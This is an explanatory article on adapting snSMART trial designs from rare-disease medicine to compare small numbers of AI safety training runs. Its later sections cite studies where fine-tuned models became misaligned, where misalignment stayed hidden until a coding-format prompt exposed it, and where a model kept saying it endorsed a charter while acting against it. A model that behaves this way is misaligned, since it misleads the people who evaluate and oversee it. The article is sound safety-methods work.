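# Sequential designs that re-randomise non-responders, for comparing a few AI training runs or safety interventions

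## Why a handful of training runs is hard to compare

A small-sample sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (snSMART) is a design that rare-disease researchers use to compare a few treatments on a small number of patients. They assign each patient to a treatment at random, check after a set period whether it has worked, and typically give the patients it has not helped a second random assignment. They then combine the results from both rounds to estimate how well each treatment works. Experiments on AI models can also have few data points, since each one may require a whole training run.

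Suppose a safety team has three recipes for teaching a language model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, and enough compute for four training runs of each. Recipe A succeeds in three of its runs, B in two and C in one. This is weak evidence that A is better than C. If the two were equally good and their four successes fell at random among their eight runs, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur 49% of the time. The team has used all its compute and still can't tell which recipe to use.

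### Runs, seeds and prompts

Each recipe is a configuration, one of the options the experiment compares (called a "treatment" in trial statistics). Each training run is a unit, the thing the team assigns to a configuration at random and repeats independently. Runs of one configuration differ because each starts from its own seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training data. A run responds if it meets a criterion the team fixed in advance, such as refusing at least 95% of the test requests, and is otherwise a non-responder.

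When comparing training recipes, each run counts as one unit however many prompts the model answers, just as a patient in a drug trial counts once however many blood-pressure readings are taken. Suppose one run of recipe A refuses 920 of 1,000 harmful requests and one run of recipe B refuses 880. A standard test that treats the answers as 2,000 independent units gives a gap that large about 3 chances in 1,000 of arising by luck. The first model probably does refuse more than the second, but the recipe may not be the reason, because two runs of the same recipe might also have refused 92% and 88%. This variation from one seed to the next is called run noise. Adding prompts takes less compute than adding runs, but it reduces only evaluation noise, which is the error in measuring one model.

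*Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) treats the training run as the unit of analysis and reports results for three runs, one per seed. It computes intervals by resampling whole runs with replacement 10,000 times. For the gain in predicting the sign of an effect, the interval is 32.2 to 52.3 percentage points, which are the results of the worst and best seeds. With three runs there are only 27 equally likely draws, and one of them (3.7%) picks the worst seed three times, so the lower 2.5% limit has to be the worst seed's result, and more resampling would not change that.

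### Error rates and intervals with four runs

The false positive rate is the chance of declaring a difference between configurations that are equally good. Researchers usually cap it at 5%. Three configurations make three pairwise comparisons, so with a 5% cap on each, the chance of at least one false positive in the experiment can be as high as 15%.

Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size when it exists, and the usual target is 80%. The safety team's power is far lower. Fisher's exact test is a common choice for small tables of successes and failures. With four runs of each configuration, it gives a two-sided p-value below 5% only if every run of one configuration responds and every run of the other fails. If recipe A works in 90% of runs and recipe C in 30%, which is a very large difference, the team's power is the chance of that perfect split, 0.9⁴ × 0.7⁴, or about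 16%.

If three of four runs respond, the estimated response rate is 75%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%. The method used to calculate this interval would produce a range containing the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments.

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the researchers believe before the experiment, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. A simple prior for a response rate can be read as a number of imaginary earlier runs. If the prior is worth two runs, one of which responded, and three of four real runs respond, the posterior mean is 4/6, or 67%. The 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, is 28% to 95%. It is a little narrower than the confidence interval and easier to interpret, because the true rate lies inside it with 95% probability if one accepts the prior.

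The choice of prior matters a great deal with four runs. A prior worth ten runs, eight of which responded, gives a posterior mean of 79%. If only two of the ten responded, the same data give 36%. In *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development*, Kidwell, Roychoudhury and colleagues (2022) warn that different priors can lead to different conclusions, particularly in small samples, and call for sensitivity analyses with alternative priors. They still favour Bayesian methods for rare diseases, partly because the results are statements that a decision-maker can use, such as an 85% probability that one treatment's response rate beats another's by at least 10%.

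### How few seeds large experiments use

Some recent studies use fewer than four runs per configuration. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) compares the Transformer, the standard language-model architecture, with a modified version at five sizes from 53 million to about 1.7 billion parameters. All the main results come from a single seed. The paper repeats the comparison with three seeds only at 131 million parameters, on half the usual amount of training data, and there the modified version's advantage is statistically significant (p < 0.005). It gives cost as the reason for under-training the largest model, and cost probably explains the single seed too. The modified version won at every size, which is some reassurance, but the paper measures seed-to-seed variation only at 131 million parameters, and the largest model is almost thirteen times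 bigger.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied what happens when developers withhold the training data for one skill. Their experiments include many small chess models, but at 7 billion parameters they had only two seeds for one skill, stating a country's capital, and one run per model for another, writing code in the programming language Rust. The measured effect of withholding data differed between the two seeds by 0.31 logits (a unit of log odds). That is more than twice the 0.14 logits by which their formula missed the effect within a seed. Two runs can show that there is noise between runs, but they give a very poor estimate of its size.

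### From rare diseases to the snSMART

Clinical researchers have faced the same problem with rare diseases, where patients rather than compute are scarce. The United States defines a rare disease as one that affects fewer than 200,000 people there, and the European Union uses a threshold of one person in 2,000. Kidwell and colleagues note that for some of these diseases, a trial struggles to enrol a reasonable number of patients even when it recruits worldwide for several years. In their example of a conventional trial for progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative brain disease, each of the two groups needs 85 patients to detect a benefit half as large as the standard deviation of the outcome with 90% power.

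*A comparison of interventional clinical trials in rare versus non-rare diseases* (Bell and Tudur Smith, 2014) analysed 2,759 registered rare-disease trials and 21,329 others. It found that 67% of the rare-disease trials had 50 participants or fewer, against 40% of the others. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* describes an even smaller trial, in a very rare autoimmune disease of children, which randomises eight patients, four to a group, and compares the groups with Fisher's exact test. The safety team is in the same position. With four per group, the test reaches significance at the 5% level only if everyone in one group succeeds and everyone in the other fails.

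Rare-disease statisticians adapted a design that was originally meant for comparing whole treatment strategies. Lavori and Dawson (2000), in *A design for testing clinical strategies*, proposed letting a patient's response to one treatment influence the random choice of the next, so that researchers could compare strategies under conditions closer to ordinary care. Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, credited them with proposing this type of trial and argued for the sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART), which randomises some or all patients more than once, usually depending on how they have responded. In Murphy's running example, a patient with alcohol dependence starts on medication or intensive behavioural therapy, and after two months a non-responder either switches to the other treatment or steps up to a combination.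 The goal is to find the rule for both decisions that produces the most days of abstinence over a year.

Murphy argues against finding the best first treatment in one trial and the best second treatment in another, because the two choices interact, sometimes for non-biological reasons. Suppose half the patients lead chaotic lives. Medication fails 30% of patients of either kind, while therapy fails 10% of those with structured lives and 50% of those with chaotic ones. The patients whom medication fails are then an even mix, but five in six of those whom therapy fails lead chaotic lives. Suppose also that stepping up helps structured patients more than switching does, and chaotic patients less. With Murphy's numbers, stepping up is the better choice after medication fails (20% of days abstinent against 17.5%) and the worse one after therapy fails (13.3% against 15.8%). The mix of patients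 among non-responders depends on the first treatment, and an snSMART has to account for this when it borrows second-stage data.

A SMART does not economise on patients when the aim is to compare strategies. Turchetta, Moodie and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for SMART studies*, give the standard formula for comparing two strategies that begin with different treatments, in a trial that re-randomises only non-responders:

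n = 4[2(1 − p) + p](z_α + z_β)² / δ²

Here n is the total number of patients, p is the response rate to the first treatment, δ is the difference between the strategies in standard deviations, and the two z terms are constants set by the false positive rate and the power. If everyone responds (p = 1), the bracket equals 1 and the formula is the same as for an ordinary two-group trial. If half respond, the bracket equals 1.5, because the second randomisation splits the non-responders between two options, so only half of them follow any given strategy. With a one-sided false positive rate of 5%, power of 90% and a difference of 0.41 standard deviations, the ordinary trial needs about 204 patients and the SMART about 306.

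Roy Tamura and colleagues described the small-sample version in 2016. Kidwell (2024) writes in a short-course outline, *Small Sample, Sequential, Multiple Assignment, Randomized Trial (snSMART) Designs and Methods*, that this work "turned standard SMART designs and analyses on their head". The design keeps the second randomisation but uses it to get more information from each patient about the initial treatments. The motivating trial, ARAMIS, aimed to enrol 90 people with isolated skin vasculitis, an inflammation of blood vessels in the skin, on three active drugs. Kidwell and colleagues report that its original analysis plan ignored the second-stage data from some participants, and that the investigators changed the protocol once Bayesian methods for pooling the two stages became available.

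Researchers use a SMART to learn which sequence of treatments is best, and an snSMART to learn how well each first-stage treatment works. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* (2025), for example, describes the cancer trial I-SPY2.2 as evaluating entire treatment strategies. *snSMART* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on software for the snSMART design, defines the design by that second purpose. Some SMARTs also look for the best treatment at a given stage, though, and *Design and Methodological Improvements for Patient-Centered Small n Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (Kidwell, 2025) reports extensions of the snSMART models that estimate sequences. The safety team with twelve runs has an snSMART question, because it wants the best recipe. If it wanted to know what to try on a model after a given recipe had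 failed, it would have a SMART question.

In this literature, even a "small" trial has more than twelve patients. The simulations in that project used 45 to 300. *SMART Design and Bayesian Methods for Rare Disease Trials* (Kidwell, 2023), a talk at a US Food and Drug Administration workshop, gives a sizing example with three treatments whose true response rates are 25%, 25% and 50%. To have an 80% chance that the 90% credible interval for the gap between the best treatment and the runner-up excludes zero, the trial needs 28 patients per treatment, or 84 in all. That is seven times the safety team's budget.

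Nobody appears to have tried the design on AI systems. Searches of arXiv and the web up to early December 2026 found no SMART or snSMART with AI training runs as its units. New methods for SMARTs continue to appear, but the applications remain clinical. For example, *Simulation-based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2026) models patients who either stay on a support programme or step up to a more intensive one. The evidence on how the snSMART performs comes from simulated patients and a few clinical trials, so any claim about its performance on training runs is an inference from those. Unlike a patient, a model can also be copied or returned to an earlier state, which directly affects the design.

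## How the two-stage design works

The standard snSMART compares three configurations, A, B and C. In a medical trial all three are active treatments, so no patient gets a placebo. It goes as follows:

1. Researchers assign each unit to A, B or C at random, with equal numbers on each.
2. Every unit stays on its configuration for a fixed period, the first stage.
3. At the end of that period, the researchers check each unit against the response criterion.
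4. Units that respond stay on the same configuration for the second stage.
5. Units that do not respond get a second random assignment, with equal chances, to one of the two configurations they have not tried.
6. After a second stage as long as the first, the researchers apply the same criterion again.

A patient who fails on A and then responds on C counts as a failure for A and a success for C. A patient who responds on A and stays there provides a second reading on A, which helps show whether the response lasts but gives no information about B or C.

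### An example with twelve units

Suppose the safety team's first stage had gone differently. Each recipe again gets four of the twelve units, but this time one unit responds on A, one on B and three on C. Suppose also that the team can apply a second recipe to a model that did not respond to the first. Of the seven non-responders, two switch to A, one to B and four to C. Two of the four that switch to C respond, and none of the others do.

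| First recipe | Units | Responded | Moved to A | Moved to B | Moved to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | – |
| All non-responders | 7 | – | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Responded in second stage | 2 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The team now has nineteen results instead of twelve, not counting the second readings from the five responders. C's response rate was 75% in the first stage and 50% in the second. With four units in each stage, the drop could easily be chance. But the units that received C in the second stage had all failed on another recipe, so they may have been harder cases. To combine the two stages into a response rate of five out of eight, the team must assume that an earlier failure doesn't affect how a unit responds to C.

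Researchers assign the second configuration at random instead of choosing it themselves. Among the units that failed on A, only chance decides which go to B and which to C, so comparing those two groups is fair.

N units with an average response rate of p yield about N(1 − p) extra observations, because each non-responder goes on to test one more configuration. In the example, p is 5/12, which gives 12 × 7/12 = 7 extra observations. The team would expect about eleven if only 10% of units responded, and about one if 90% did. The design therefore gains most over a single-stage design when configurations usually fail, and almost nothing when they usually work.

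The extra observations do not fall evenly. With n units per configuration, the expected number that move to C is:

(n/2) × [(1 − p_A) + (1 − p_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the response rates of A and B, and the factor of one half appears because half the failures on each go to C. If the true rates of A, B and C are 25%, 25% and 75%, C gets on average three of the seven extra observations, and A and B get two each. The best configuration tends to get the most second-stage data because the others fail more often, which helps if the aim is to learn about the best one.

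Each extra observation requires a second stage. This is worthwhile when patients are scarce and there is plenty of time, but the second stage also uses compute, which is a problem for a team that is short of it. Making the response criterion stricter would not help much. More units would fail and enter the second stage, but a criterion that no configuration can meet gives no information about which one is best.

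### ARAMIS

ARAMIS, the skin vasculitis trial, compares azathioprine, colchicine and dapsone. Doctors already prescribe all three for the disease, mostly based on case series and expert opinion. *Protocol for a randomized multicenter study for isolated skin vasculitis (ARAMIS)* (Micheletti, Pagnoux and colleagues, 2020) reports that the only randomised trial of colchicine had 20 patients and found no significant benefit over placebo after a month.

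Patients start on one of the three drugs, assigned at random in equal proportions, and the main measurement comes at six months. Those whose drug has failed move at random to one of the other two, and the main measurement is repeated six months later. A patient has responded if they have had no new skin lesions in the previous three months. A patient who has had at most one mild flare a month, with no more than three lesions each time, has also responded if the doctor rates the disease as minimal and the patient reports some improvement.

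ARAMIS departs from the six steps above in several ways. Doctors can declare a failure any time after three months, so first stages vary in length. Patients who respond but relapse between months 6 and 12 are also re-randomised, as are those who stop a drug because of side effects. Patients who cannot take one of the drugs, or for whom it failed before they joined, can go straight into the second stage, up to about a tenth of the 90 places. These rules make it easier to fill a trial in a rare disease, but they also blur what "non-responder" means, because the group includes both people for whom a drug did nothing and people who could not tolerate it. For those who enter the second stage directly, the first result comes from their medical history, and the drug they had taken was not randomly assigned.

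The Vasculitis Clinical Research Consortium's *A randomized multicenter study for isolated skin vasculitis (ARAMIS)* explains that a patient can be in the study for up to eighteen months, including up to twelve on a successful second drug.

The planned enrollment is 90 patients, with 30 on each drug in the first stage. Assuming that the best drug would work in 50% of patients and the next best in 25%, the planners calculated 68% power with a two-sided false positive rate of 10%. This power is below the usual 80%, even though the false positive rate is twice the usual 5%. Micheletti and colleagues call the trial a pilot that might precede a larger one. If the third drug also works in 25% of patients, about 60 of the 90 would need a second drug, and the trial would yield about 150 results.

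The original analysis was frequentist, relying on long-run error rates rather than a prior. The investigators would take the drug with the best first-stage response rate and compare it with the better of the other two. They would average the gaps in response rate from the two stages, weighting the first 0.7 and the second 0.3. A lead of 20 percentage points in the first stage and 10 in the second would count as a lead of 17. They chose 0.7 because it gave the most power in simulations.

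This plan left out some of the second-stage data, which was not unusual. According to *Improving Trial Design and Analysis for Treatments for Rare Diseases*, most methods for analysing snSMARTs used only the first stage. Kidwell and colleagues describe the Bayesian plan that replaced this one. It uses evidence and expert opinion to set priors for each drug's response rate and for the parameters that link the two stages. The investigators intend to report the posterior distributions without any hypothesis test.

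The change may have improved the trial's chances of a clear answer. Kidwell's slides in FDA's *Addressing Challenges in the Design and Analysis of Rare Disease Clinical Trials* (2023) include a sample-size example that assumes much the same response rates. In that example, the Bayesian analysis has a 78% chance of separating the best drug from the runner-up with 28 patients per drug. The original plan had a 68% chance with 30 per drug. The two figures come from different simulations, though, and the priors may explain part of the gap.

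The protocol also provides for an interim analysis after 45 patients, when the investigators could drop a drug. *A Bayesian group sequential small n sequential multiple‐assignment randomized trial* (Chao, Braun and colleagues, 2020) presents a rule for doing so.

ARAMIS has taken much longer than planned. Recruitment began in August 2017, and Micheletti and colleagues expected the trial to finish by the end of 2020. ClinicalTrialsFind's *A Randomized Multicenter Study for Isolated Skin Vasculitis*, a copy of the official registry record as updated in January 2026, lists it as still recruiting, with completion due in December 2028. Five of its twelve American sites were recruiting and seven had finished. The trial therefore can't yet show how well the design works in practice. Kidwell's slides suggest that trials without a placebo, such as ARAMIS, should recruit more easily. The slow progress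 of ARAMIS is only weak evidence against that idea, because it is a single trial in a very rare disease and ran through a pandemic.

### A version with a placebo and two doses

Drug developers often need to know whether a drug beats a placebo and which dose to use. Wang and colleagues describe an snSMART that addresses both questions. In the first stage, equal numbers of participants take a placebo, a low dose and a high dose. Their treatment in the second stage depends on which of these they took first.

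| First stage | Result | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Response or no response | Low or high dose, at random |
| Low dose | Response or no response | Low or high dose, at random |
| High dose | Response | Low or high dose, at random |
| High dose | No response | High dose |

Everyone is randomly assigned a second time except the people who do not respond to the high dose. This reverses the rule in the three-drug design, where non-responders switch and responders stay, probably because a patient who gets nothing from the high dose has little to gain from a lower one, whereas a patient who responds to it might do as well on less. According to Kidwell's slides, developers often proceed with the highest dose even though a low one could be just as effective and easier to tolerate.

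The N(1 − p) count does not apply here. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, the estimated response rates are 9% on placebo, 40% on the low dose and 73% on the high dose. At those rates, about 91% of participants would get a second random assignment. Some of them would get the dose they were already taking, so only about 62% of all participants would try something new.

No one takes the placebo in the second stage. This makes the trial more attractive to patients, but the placebo response rate is then estimated mostly from a third of the participants, each observed once. The analysis can compensate with a prior from earlier trials or from natural history studies, which track how a disease develops. An AI version might compare an unmodified training recipe with a weak and a strong form of one safety intervention. It would need good data on how often the unmodified recipe succeeds, which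 a developer may already have from earlier runs.

SPITFIRE, a trial in boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, came close to this design. It had a placebo and two dose levels over two phases, but it re-randomised only the placebo group, and its primary analysis used only first-phase data.

The outcome can also be a continuous score rather than a yes-or-no response. *Design and Analysis Considerations for Utilizing a Mapping Function* (Hartman, Tamura and colleagues, 2020) adapts the three-treatment design to such scores. A patient's probability of staying on the first treatment then depends on their first-stage score, rather than on whether they are classed as a responder.

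### Crossover trials and ordinary SMARTs

In the simplest crossover trial, half the patients take A and then B, and the other half take B and then A. Everyone switches, whether or not the first treatment worked. Kidwell's slides call the snSMART a "restricted crossover design" because only the non-responders switch.

Moving only the non-responders yields less data. A two-period crossover with twelve units gives 24 observations, compared with 19 in the example, and allows a comparison within every unit. But patients don't have to give up a treatment that is working, which Kidwell and colleagues expect to help with recruitment and reduce the number of patients who drop out or stop following their treatment. A training run cannot drop out, so an AI team would need another reason to move only the non-responders, such as saving compute.

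An ordinary SMART often offers different options in its two stages. In an example from *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing experimental designs for digital interventions, researchers randomise 400 people to a mobile component alone or with prompts. After two weeks, they randomise the early non-responders (half the total in this example) between two further components, called Sessions and Sessions+. The results for Sessions don't help estimate how well the mobile component works on its own, because Sessions is a different component.

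An snSMART offers the same options in both stages, so a second-stage result on option C is evidence about C. Its two stages are also equally long, which distinguishes it from a classic SMART (Wang, Kidwell and Roychoudhury, 2023, *Dynamic Enrichment of Bayesian Small Sample, Sequential, Multiple Assignment Randomized Trial (snSMART)*).

Some trials that researchers call small-sample SMARTs work differently. Kidwell and colleagues group InPACT, a penile cancer trial, with ARAMIS. InPACT randomises men before surgery to chemotherapy, chemoradiotherapy or neither, and later randomises those at high risk of recurrence between two further treatments. The second randomisation compares treatments after surgery, so the trial cannot borrow its second-stage data as ARAMIS does. InPACT also aims to enrol 400 men, which is not small even for an ordinary SMART.

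*A review of use of external data and update on reporting standards* (Egesa, Bonnett and colleagues, 2025) found 80 SMARTs published up to June 2024, of which 35 were complete and 45 were protocols. The completed trials had a median of 360 participants, with the middle half between 160 and 491 and a full range of 61 to 2,876. ARAMIS, with a target of 90, is small by this standard. The safety team has twelve units, about a fifth as many as the smallest completed trial and a third as many as the smallest planned trial, which was to have 36 participants.

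The review also shows that SMARTs and snSMARTs overlap more in purpose than their definitions suggest. In 57 of the 80 trials, the primary aim concerned only the first-stage treatments, and only 14 trials had a primary aim of comparing whole strategies. A trial with several hundred participants may be able to compare its first-stage treatments well enough from the first random assignment, but one with 90 patients, or twelve training runs, also needs evidence from the second stage.

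Ordinary SMARTs also often re-randomise only non-responders. Egesa and colleagues counted 62 trials that do this, 10 that re-randomise everyone and 8 that re-randomise only responders.

### What the design assumes

Second-stage results are good evidence about first-stage response rates only under certain conditions. Kidwell's slides and Wang and colleagues' software paper give most of them:

- The condition is stable, so a unit would be in much the same state at the start of both stages if nobody treated it. If patients tend to recover unaided, second-stage treatments look better than they are, and if patients get worse, the treatments look less effective. For this reason, the design's developers recommend it for chronic diseases that change little over the trial.
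- The two stages are equally long. A drug that takes five months to work would look useless in a three-month stage and effective in a six-month one.
- There is no carry-over. Trials can leave a washout period between treatments so that the first one wears off. If A makes patients more likely to respond to whatever comes next, some of the credit that C receives in the second stage belongs to A.
- There is one endpoint, and researchers judge both stages by it. If they relaxed the criterion in the second stage, a rise in the response rate would say nothing about the treatments.
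- Few data are missing. The completed SMARTs in Egesa and colleagues' review lost a median of 11.3% of participants in the first stage and 17.5% in the second. At the second rate, the twelve-unit example would lose about one of its seven second-stage results.

The usual models simplify by not adjusting for differences between patients, such as age or severity. ARAMIS partly addresses this by randomising patients separately at each stage, according to their type of vasculitis and whether they were already taking the steroid prednisone. With four units per configuration, there is little room for such subdivision.

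The models also often assume that the first-stage outcome affects the second-stage outcome in the same way whichever treatment came first. In the example, a failure on A would change a unit's chance of responding to C by the same factor as a failure on B. This assumption would be wrong if A and C worked by the same mechanism and B by a different one, because a unit that resisted A would then be especially likely to resist C. Kidwell's slides recommend testing how much the results depend on these assumptions by running simulations at the design stage and comparing the Bayesian results with a frequentist analysis afterwards.

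With only twelve units, the team cannot tell from the data whether the assumptions hold, so it has to judge them in advance from what it knows about the units. A saved model does not recover or deteriorate in storage, but carry-over depends on whether the team starts the second stage from the failed model or an earlier copy.

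## Training runs and model checkpoints as experimental units

Developers build a language model in phases. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a very large corpus, and fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, for example to refuse dangerous requests. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that they can test, duplicate or go back to. The table lists a proposed AI counterpart for each part of a trial.

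| In a trial | In an AI experiment |
|---|---|
| Patient | A training run with its own seed |
| Treatment | A configuration, such as a recipe for teaching refusals |
| Length of a stage | A fixed number of training steps or tokens |
| Response | The model meets a preset criterion on a safety test |
| Repeated readings from one patient | Many prompts, repeated answers or several checkpoints from one run |
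| Washout period | Restoring the checkpoint from before the first configuration |
| Patient who drops out | A run that crashes, or that researchers exclude |

### Choosing the unit

The experimental unit depends on the stage of training at which the configurations differ. If they differ in pretraining, each unit is an entire pretraining run. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared four such configurations in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens (word fragments) and introduced safety data, such as rewritten harmful web pages and example refusals, at the start, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. When the models generated answers in the ordinary way, those that got the safety data after 20% or 60% of the tokens were often the safest.

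If the configurations differ only in fine-tuning, every run can start from the same pretrained model, and the unit is a fine-tuning run. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a mixture of ordinary chats and bad medical advice. The configurations were different ways of cleaning up the advice, with three runs of each. Such runs cost far less than pretraining, but they only show how the configurations compare on one base model. The evidence for Epifano's main comparison is stronger because the result also held on a second base model, Gemma 4 12B.

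Checkpoints are easier to miscount than training runs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in sequence (writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions). They tried all six orders and tested the model after each task, which gives 18 scores per model. These scores are not independent, because each checkpoint builds on the one before it. The six sequences are not fully separate either. Orders that begin with the same task have identical scores after it, which suggests that they share a run or at least a seed.

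Copies of a failed model can also make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose one run of recipe A fails, and the team makes ten copies and fine-tunes five with B and five with C, using a different seed for each copy. The team has ten units for testing whether B or C works better on that particular model, but only one for testing which works better after A fails in general, because all ten copies come from the same failed run.

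Published error bars may leave out run noise. In Sam and colleagues' charts of attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, the error bands show the standard deviation over five seeds. These are probably seeds for sampling answers from a single trained model, because the paper describes the results from a second, search-based way of generating answers as deterministic, and those results would vary across five separately pretrained models. The bands therefore seem to show only evaluation noise, and a second pretraining run with the same start time could have landed well outside them.

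Counting repeated tests of one model as separate units can make equally good training recipes look different. Suppose a team runs each of two equally good recipes once and tests each resulting model five times. Runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured over three seeds of one Llama sequence. Repeated tests of the same model vary with a standard deviation of one point. A t-test comparing the two averages will then give a significant difference at the 5% level about 70% of the time if it treats the ten scores as ten units. Testing each model more often makes such false positives more likely, because it shrinks the estimated error without adding any runs.

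### What counts as a response

A safety criterion should also cover harmless requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 examples of safe behaviour to the 5,000 training examples for each task. Averaged over three of the six orders, Mistral's attack success fell to 1.0%, from 52.1% before any fine-tuning. But the model also refused 66.4% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 13.0%. A criterion based on attack success alone would count these runs as responders, although many users would find the models close to unusable. The safety team could require, for example, attack success below 5% and refusal of harmless requests below 20% at the end of each stage.

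Researchers already sometimes judge whole training runs as successes or failures. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 ten times on data that leads it to answer as Hitler. They added a prompt to the training data that makes this behaviour look like role-play, so that the model would not adopt the persona generally. This worked in nine of the ten runs, and they left the tenth out of the rest of the analysis. That was reasonable because they were looking for hidden problems in models that seem clean. In an snSMART, however, the tenth run would be the non-responder and the only unit to get a second assignment. Leaving it out would make the technique look more reliable than it is.

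### Stability and stage length

A model that is still being trained may not meet the design's requirement of a stable condition. All of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences without safety examples ended with higher attack success than they started with, even though the tasks were harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code were misaligned on unrelated questions after 40 steps, but models stopped at step 8 had learned the task and were still aligned. If the safety team mixes ordinary task training into both stages, its models may get less safe during the experiment, which would make configurations look weaker in the second stage than in the first.

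An already trained model may need far fewer training steps than a fresh one, so giving every stage the same number of steps may not make the stages comparable. Marosi and Antal trained chess models without the examples that teach how to respond to check, and then returned the examples. The models learned the skill with 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3.1–7.5% if one includes the 50 warm-up steps used to rebuild the optimiser state (the running averages that determine the size of each weight update). With such short stages, a team has to decide in advance whether the warm-up steps count.

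### Order effects and carry-over in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the change lasts until later training alters them, whereas a drug wears off. If a team applies B to a model that has failed on A, B starts from a different model than it would have in the first stage.

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the order of the fine-tuning tasks made a large difference. Attacks on Llama succeeded 5.8% of the time before fine-tuning and between 19.6% and 52.1% of the time after all three tasks, depending on the order. For Mistral, the rate was 52.1% before and between 57.9% and 76.2% after. The effect of a single task also changed with its position. Training on science questions raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points when it came first, and by 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last, depending on the order of the other two tasks. Code training raised Mistral's rate by 7.1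 points when it came first and lowered it by 15.0 or 8.7 points when it came last. Most orders had a single run, but in the one order they repeated, the variation between seeds was much smaller than these gaps.

These tasks were not safety interventions, though, and the order mattered much less when every stage included safety training. When each task's data included the same safe examples and the training also penalised drift from the original model's outputs, the six orders ended at 6.2–8.8% for Mistral and 0.8–2.1% for Llama. An snSMART on safety recipes lies between the two cases, because both stages would include safety training, but of different kinds. According to Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) found that safety declined more when capability tuning followed safety tuning than in the reverse order.

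A first stage can also improve a model while making the next stage less effective. Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, used reinforcement learning to raise the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to 38.5% on seven mathematics and science tests. They then trained it to imitate a larger model, and its score fell to 28.4%. When a short round of supervised training, in which the model learns from worked examples, came first, the same imitation training reached 35.4%, compared with 33.6% without it. *SRFT* (2025) found that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning worked well, but that models that had already been through reinforcement learning could learn little from supervised training. If safety recipes behave like this, a model that has failed on A may respond less well to B only because it was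 trained on A first.

Some effects of early training persist through all later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave a model extra pretraining text about aligned AI. After identical further training, the model gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model pretrained on unfiltered text. A model that got extra text about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the baselines, so carry-over can run in the opposite direction to what the training data would suggest.

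Later training can also hide an earlier problem from the usual tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned on questions unrelated to code (emergent misalignment). They then trained it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, with three seeds for each amount. After 10,000 examples, the models looked aligned on the standard questions. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the prompt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The effect was much larger in a related experiment that mixed the insecure code with chat data from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with the coding prompt and fewer than 0.4% without it.

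In other cases, a small amount of later training undoes most of the effect of earlier training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for dispatching ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in testing, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The two versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so a team that measured response by asking the models what they value would have missed the drop.

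Repair can be just as quick. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that light fine-tuning easily reverses emergent misalignment, but cautions that this may not apply to other kinds of misalignment. Epifano puts the fine-tuning needed at 35 training steps, but also cites a study in which the apparently rapid repair largely disappeared once the researchers matched the length of the models' answers, so the speed is uncertain.

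Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and few used safety recipes as both the first and second configurations. Still, they make the no-carry-over assumption hard to defend when the second stage starts from the failed model. Carry-over may be small for the behaviour B targets directly and much larger for behaviour the test does not cover.

### Rolling back

If the safety team saved a checkpoint before applying A, it can restore it and apply B to the same weights that A started from, which removes all carry-over in the model. To make the stages comparable, B should also start with the same optimiser state in the second stage as in the first.

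The researchers' knowledge does carry over from the first stage to the second. If they adjust B after seeing how A failed, the second-stage B is a new configuration, and its results provide little evidence about the original B.

Rolling back only undoes what happened after the checkpoint. A problem that comes from pretraining, like the 25-point gap in *Alignment Pretraining*, will still be there in the restored model. But developers may not need to go all the way back. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, so a checkpoint from partway through the same run can be free of it. In an snSMART, a partial rollback would keep some of A's effects, and so some carry-over.

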